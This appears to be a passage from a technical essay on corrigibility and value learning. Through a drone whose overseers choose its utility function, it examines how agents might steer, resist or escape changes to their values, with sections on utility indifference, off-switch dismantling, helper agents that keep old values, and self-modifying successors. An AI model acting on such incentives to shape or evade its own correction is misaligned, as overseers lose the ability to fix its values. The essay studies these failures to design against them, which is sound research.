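If designers can't break the link between an agent's choice and its values, they can still change how the agent responds to that link. The drone whose overseers predicted its route is a useful test case. The overseers installed u₁ if they predicted the detour and u₂ otherwise, and they are right 80% of the time. The drone can reach a utility of 3 under u₁ and 1 under u₂, and taking the detour lowers either by 1. An evidential drone expects 1.6 from the detour and 1.4 from the direct route, so it takes the detour. A good remedy would make it fly direct without making it worse at learning or planning.

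### Ignoring what the act reveals about values

Demski proposed that the AI with the idealized society should act as if it could influence only the real world. If the drone likewise ignores any influence its choice has on its values, the probability of u₁ stays at 0.5 whichever route the drone considers. The detour is then worth 1 and the direct route 2, as for a causal drone, so the drone takes the direct route.

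The drone doesn't have to follow CDT about anything else. It could hold the weights of its candidates fixed and still treat its acts as evidence about ordinary facts, such as how much money is in a box.

Demski's proposal is stricter than CDT in that it also excludes an agent's causal influence on its own values. If the overseers installed the values after the flight, according to the route the drone actually took, a drone using CDT would take the detour to get u₁. The difference matters in the idealized society, where the AI's copy can causally change the verdict. An agent that counts only its influence on the real world has no reason to look for a way out of the simulation, even if it thinks it might be the copy.

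The rule must still let observations change the weights. If the drone kept both candidates at 0.5 after reading the file, it would have no use for the file and would repeat the mistake in the naive version of Cake or Death. So the designers must fix only the average of the drone's later probabilities. In effect, they impose conservation of expected ethics on the drone's planning, even though its beliefs violate it.

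Demski defends the rule with an idea from the philosophers Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein, that you should change your beliefs to fit the world but change the world to fit your goals. An agent that acts so as to have values that are easier to satisfy is changing its goals to fit the world. Demski suspects that CDT, indifference and an agent's willingness to accept correction are closely connected for this reason, though he warns that the picture is "a little too clean".

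Fixing the weights makes the agent ignore true information. Suppose the drone must choose a cargo together with its route, before anyone opens the file. One cargo has value only under u₁, the other only under u₂. With fixed weights, flying direct seems to be worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 with the u₁ cargo and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 with the u₂ cargo, so the drone takes the u₁ cargo. But the overseers have probably given u₂ to a drone that flies direct. Counting that evidence, the u₁ cargo is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the u₂ cargo 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the u₂ cargo would have been the better choice.

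Treutlein's smoke-lover made a similar mistake when it abstained, although smoking would have gained it 10. In the comments on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Treutlein doubts that any variant of CDT can avoid such mistakes altogether. Unless the agent is certain of its type from the start, there are always payoffs that make a causal smoke-lover wrongly abstain.

The drone needs a rule that uses the evidence when choosing the cargo but not when choosing the route. Jeffrey's ratifiability test does this here. It accepts an act only if the act still looks best once the agent knows it will choose that act. A drone that learns it will fly direct with the u₂ cargo has no better alternative, and each of the other three combinations fails the test. Ratifiability isn't a general solution, though, because in other cases it permits several acts or none.

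### A model of value updates that leaves the agent out

The forum post that introduced the sandwich drone suggests changing the agent's model instead, so that the agent predicts changes in its values as if its own acts had no influence on them.

The post applies this to the program that flags handwritten nines and learns from people's corrections. The program's model leaves out the effect that rewriting people's brains would have on their corrections, so the program has no incentive to do so. It still has an incentive to learn in a narrow sense, since it would choose unscored practice rounds that update its values.

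The drone flies direct only if the model leaves out both the correlation between route and file and any causal influence between them. The probability of u₁ is then 0.5 for both routes.

Whether this amounts to a false belief depends on what else the drone believes. If the restricted model is its only account of the file, it does have a false belief. After flying direct, it would accept an even bet that the file contains u₁, although the chance is only 20%.

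Armstrong rejected a design of this kind for an AI with an off switch. People had suggested making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. He objected that "nobody will ever press the button" is hard to define in basic terms, and that giving a potential superintelligence false beliefs could have unpredictable and dangerous results.

The drone could instead keep an accurate model for everything else, including its bets, and use the restricted one only to weight its candidates. It then needn't believe anything false. To see this, give it the true probabilities but multiply the score from each candidate U by P(U) / P(U | a). For the detour, this multiplies the score under u₁ by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and the score under u₂ by 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. For the direct route, the multipliers are the other way round:

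Detour: 0.8 × 0.625 × 2 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0 = 1
Direct: 0.2 × 2.5 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 1 = 2

The restricted model gave these same values, so we can't tell from the drone's choice of route whether it has false beliefs or merely unusual values, though we can tell from its bets.

An agent with accurate beliefs outside its restricted model can still plan badly. Suppose the drone can stay at home for a utility of 1.5 under either candidate. It flies direct instead, because flying direct has an expected utility of 2 in its restricted model. Drones that fly direct actually get 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 on average. An agent that followed Demski's rule with its weights fixed at 0.5 would make the same mistake.

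The restricted model also gives poor guidance about how to learn. If a programmer answers correctly 90% of the time in the morning and 60% of the time when she is tired, the agent should ask her in the morning. But choosing when to ask is one of the agent's own acts, and it affects how likely the answer is to be correct. An agent whose model leaves out all such influence can't tell that the morning is better.

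### Compensating the agent for a change of values

Armstrong prefers to adjust the agent's utilities. His value-change indifference is for an agent that follows one utility function at a time, rather than a weighted mixture of candidates. The agent follows u until a signal switches it to v. A random process almost always lets the signal through, but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently.

Let u→v be the event that the signal gets through, and u→u the event that the process blocks it. Before the signal, the agent maximises u + C, where C is a constant left over from earlier changes. If the signal gets through, the agent's utility function becomes:

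U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C

The formula subtracts the utility the agent can expect to achieve under v and adds the utility it could have expected to achieve under u if it had kept u. Both expectations are constants after the change, so the agent then maximises v. Armstrong assumes that the agent can produce only a bounded amount of utility, since otherwise the expectations might be infinite.

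The proof that the agent won't interfere with the change works by cancelling the expected value of v. Before the signal arrives, the agent expects v to be E(v | u→v) if the change happens. The formula subtracts exactly this amount, so v adds nothing to the value of any plan. Only E(u | u→u) remains, so the agent acts as if it would keep u forever.

Armstrong concludes from this that the agent is indifferent between switching to v and switching to some other function w, if it can choose between them without affecting u, and that it is also indifferent between acts that would make v easier or harder to satisfy.

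Those results concern acts that bring about a change, but the same cancellation covers acts that are only evidence. Suppose the signal gets through and the agent doesn't know which function will arrive. For any act a, its expected utility, apart from C, is:

Σᵥ P(v | a) × [E(v | a, u→v) − E(v | a, u→v)] + E(u | a, u→u)

The bracket is zero for every v, so it doesn't matter how much the act changes P(v | a). The subtracted expectation must take account of the act, as it does in Armstrong's proofs.

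Under this design, the drone follows an initial utility function, u₀, until someone opens the file. Here u₀ counts only the flight itself, so the detour is worth −1 and the direct route 0. After the detour, the drone can reach 2 under u₁ or 0 under u₂, and the formula subtracts whichever value applies. After the direct route, the drone can reach 3 or 1, and the formula subtracts that value too. Only the values under u₀ are left, so the drone flies direct however accurate the overseers are.

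The design also doesn't need a common scale. Multiplying u₂ by 3 or adding 1 to it changed the evidential drone's choice, but under this design any such change cancels out. However, the term for u is still an ordinary expected utility, so an indifferent agent that uses EDT will still treat its acts as evidence about anything that u depends on.

The main drawback of indifference is that the agent has no reason to learn its values. The indifferent drone would give up nothing to have the file opened, and it would destroy the file if that made the flight slightly cheaper. Armstrong says the same of an AI indifferent to its off switch. It won't defend itself against the switch, but it may take the switch apart if it needs the materials. Designers could add a preference for learning, which would make the agent no longer fully indifferent, though Armstrong thinks they could estimate the effect precisely.

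The agent will also give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. Suppose the drone could gain 0.01 under u₀ by draining its battery before anyone opened the file, but could then achieve nothing under u₁ or u₂. It would drain the battery, because the formula compensates for the loss under either function. A drone that used Dewey's rule with equal weights would see this as losing 2 to gain 0.01. Armstrong admits the behavior may be undesirable, but says indifference requires it.

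The agent also fails to plan sensibly for its present values. Suppose it can increase u by 5 now or by 6 later, but not both, and it knows that it will have switched to v by then. It waits, because it plans as if it will still care about u. When the time comes, it no longer cares about u and does not increase it. Armstrong presents this as a strength, since it shows that the agent does not plan strategically around the change.

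Finally, the agent may build other agents that lack the update rule. Armstrong attributes this objection to a paper on corrigibility he co-wrote with Nate Soares and others. An agent that maximises u has a reason to build helpers that maximise u, but no reason to make their values change when its own do. After it switches to v, they will still pursue u. For the same reason, it may neglect the machinery that updates its own values.

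### The next act or the whole policy

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) defines two forms of EDT for agents that face several decisions. An action-evidential agent updates only on the act it is about to perform, while a policy-evidential agent updates on everything its policy would have it do, including in situations that may never arise.

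In one example, a parasite makes people fond of cats and causes unpleasant symptoms. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and it may later meet a kitten. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet the kitten, because petting it would suggest that they were infected. The policy-evidential agent takes this planned refusal as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't treat the refusal as evidence until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

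The difference affects whether the drone wants to learn its values early. Suppose someone offers to open the file before it chooses a route, and accepting is not itself evidence of the contents. Once it has seen the file, it will fly direct whatever the file contains. An action-evidential drone considers only the act of accepting, so it still gives u₁ a probability of 0.5 and values the offer at 2. A policy-evidential drone counts its later direct flight as evidence for u₂, and values the offer at 1.4. If the drone refuses, the overseers open the file right after it has chosen its route. The results are:

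| Rule | Open the file early | Keep it closed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | 2 | 1.6, by the detour | Open it |
| Policy-evidential | 1.4 | 1.6, by the detour | Keep it closed |
| Causal | 2 | 2, by flying direct | Indifferent |

Conditioning on the next act removes the drone's motive to stay ignorant, but not its motive to take the detour when the file is closed. It also makes the drone too optimistic. Overseers who foresee that it will open the file and fly direct usually give it u₂, so drones of this kind average 1.4 rather than 2.

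A policy-evidential drone could plan to do something extremely improbable if the file contained u₂, in an attempt to make u₂ less likely. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that tries to prevent rain in this way, and they answer that the plan would usually fail. They require policies to be time consistent, which means that the agent must still want to follow the policy when the time comes. Once it had started to rain, the improbable act would usually not be the best one.

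For CDT, intervening on the whole policy provably gives the same prediction for the next observation as intervening on the next act. But the paper's definition of sequential CDT does not reliably stop the drone from taking the detour. All the paper's agents treat *past* acts as evidence, and they value later steps by the beliefs they will have at those steps.

If the overseers open the file right after the drone chooses a route, the causal drone gives u₁ a probability of 0.5 and flies direct. If the drone has to land before they open the file, its route will be a past act by then, and after a detour it will give u₁ a probability of 0.8. The formula already uses this later probability while the drone is choosing its route. The detour then scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 − 1 = 1.6 and the direct route 1.4, so the short delay makes the causal drone take the detour. To prevent this, the drone has to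 evaluate its entire plan with the probabilities it had before its first act.

### Choosing before any values are known

Updateless choice moves the decision even earlier. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* defines updateless CDT as the result of having a causal agent choose a policy as soon as it exists, and updateless EDT as the result of having an evidential agent do so.

Making a causal drone updateless can give it the motive the designers want to remove. If the overseers study its program after it has adopted a policy, the policy causes their prediction. Adopting the detour is then worth 1.6 and adopting the direct route 1.4, so an updateless CDT drone takes the detour. If the overseers made their prediction before the drone existed, an updateless CDT drone takes the direct route, but an updateless EDT drone still takes the detour.

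Everitt and colleagues describe a similar effect in Newcomb's problem. A causal agent will pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes, if it can sign before the prediction is made. The fine makes taking only the opaque box the better choice, so the predictor fills that box.

An updateless value learner also needs a way to rank policies before it has learned its values. The LessWrong page *updateless decision theory* takes a utility function as given and defines the best policy as one that maximises it. Timeless decision theory, a related theory, has the same gap. It evaluates an act by treating it as the output of the agent's calculation and tracing everything that depends on that output. According to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, the theory as formulated doesn't cover an agent that can't observe its own utility function.

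One could rank policies by the agent's initial mixture of candidate utility functions. In Cake or Death, always causing three deaths would then rank above doing whatever the programmer says, as in the naive version, and the agent would commit to three deaths before hearing any evidence. One could instead score each possible world by the utility function that is correct there. Following the programmer is then the better policy, and the agent learns. But this scoring needs a common scale for the candidates and a probability for each, and under updateless EDT the choice of policy can change those probabilities.

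A contributor to a forum discussion of updateless decision theory found it suspicious that an agent should forget who and where it is but remember what it cares about. The contributor suggested that the earlier self might choose a rule for learning values as well as a policy. In the first version, which the contributor then withdrew, the earlier self picked the pair that did best by whatever utility function the rule produced. In the drone example, a rule that ignores the file and always returns u₁ yields 3, while a rule that follows the file yields only 2 on average if both functions are equally likely. The earlier self would therefore ignore the file and choose the values that are easier to satisfy.

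In the revised version, the earlier self has its own preferences, including some about how its values should develop, and uses them to choose both the policy and the learning rule. It might then tell the later agent to change its utility function. The contributor argued that this is no stranger than telling the agent to change its policy, since everyone acquires their values somehow.

A critic replied that once the learning rule is fixed, its results are just more observations, which ordinary updateless choice can handle. The critic also thought this picture suited only rigid values, and would leave the agent at the mercy of possible worlds in which its goals were easy to achieve. The contributor accepted some of this. If paperclips are hard to make and lollipops easy, but it could have been the reverse, an updateless paperclip maximiser would give its resources to a lollipop maximiser that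 would have done the same for it. But the contributor denied that an agent must accept every such bargain, and said it would be crazy to hand everything to a pain maximiser because pain happened to be easy to produce.

### Whether the agent would keep its rule

A remedy is of little use if the agent replaces it. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden asks what an evidential agent would turn itself into if it could. In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a program to act for them, and each program can then pay $1 to send the other person $10. They can choose either a program that always refuses to pay or an updateless evidential program, which expects the other person's program to do as it does if both are of this kind.

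Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will choose the updateless program. If she chose it too, her program would pay, because it would calculate the expected gain from paying as 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. But Alice's choice is no evidence about what Bob chooses or what his program does. She therefore expects that paying would cost her $1 and gain her nothing, so she chooses the program that refuses. Finnveden concludes that an evidential agent wants its successor to act on the correlations the agent had when it made the change, not on the successor's own.

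The same reasoning could lead an evidential drone to remove its motive for the detour. Suppose a hidden cause links the file to the route the drone chooses for itself, but not to any program it installs. Taking the detour itself is worth 1.6. Installing a program that flies direct is worth 2, so the drone should install it, and would give up as much as 0.4 of that value to do so.

This goes beyond Finnveden's argument, which assumes that nobody predicts anyone else and that agents are correlated only because they might be following similar algorithms. If the overseers foresaw which program the drone would install, they would give u₂ to a drone that installed a direct flier. Installing one would then be worth only 1.4, and the drone would keep its motive. Rewriting itself doesn't help the AI with the idealized society either. An exact copy would face the same choice of successor, so the AI's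 choice would be evidence of what the copy installed.

Finnveden adds that the successor would want to investigate how strongly its parent was correlated with others, and would adjust its behavior accordingly. So if the AI replaced itself, its successor might look for evidence of how closely the copy had matched the original, and interfere only if the match was close enough.

A causal drone that expects overseers to study it tomorrow has the opposite problem. It can still influence their prediction today, so it will install a program that takes the detour. Demski's rule avoids this if the drone also applies it to the choice of a successor. With both candidates held at 0.5, a program that takes the detour is worth 1 and one that flies direct is worth 2, no matter when the overseers make their prediction.
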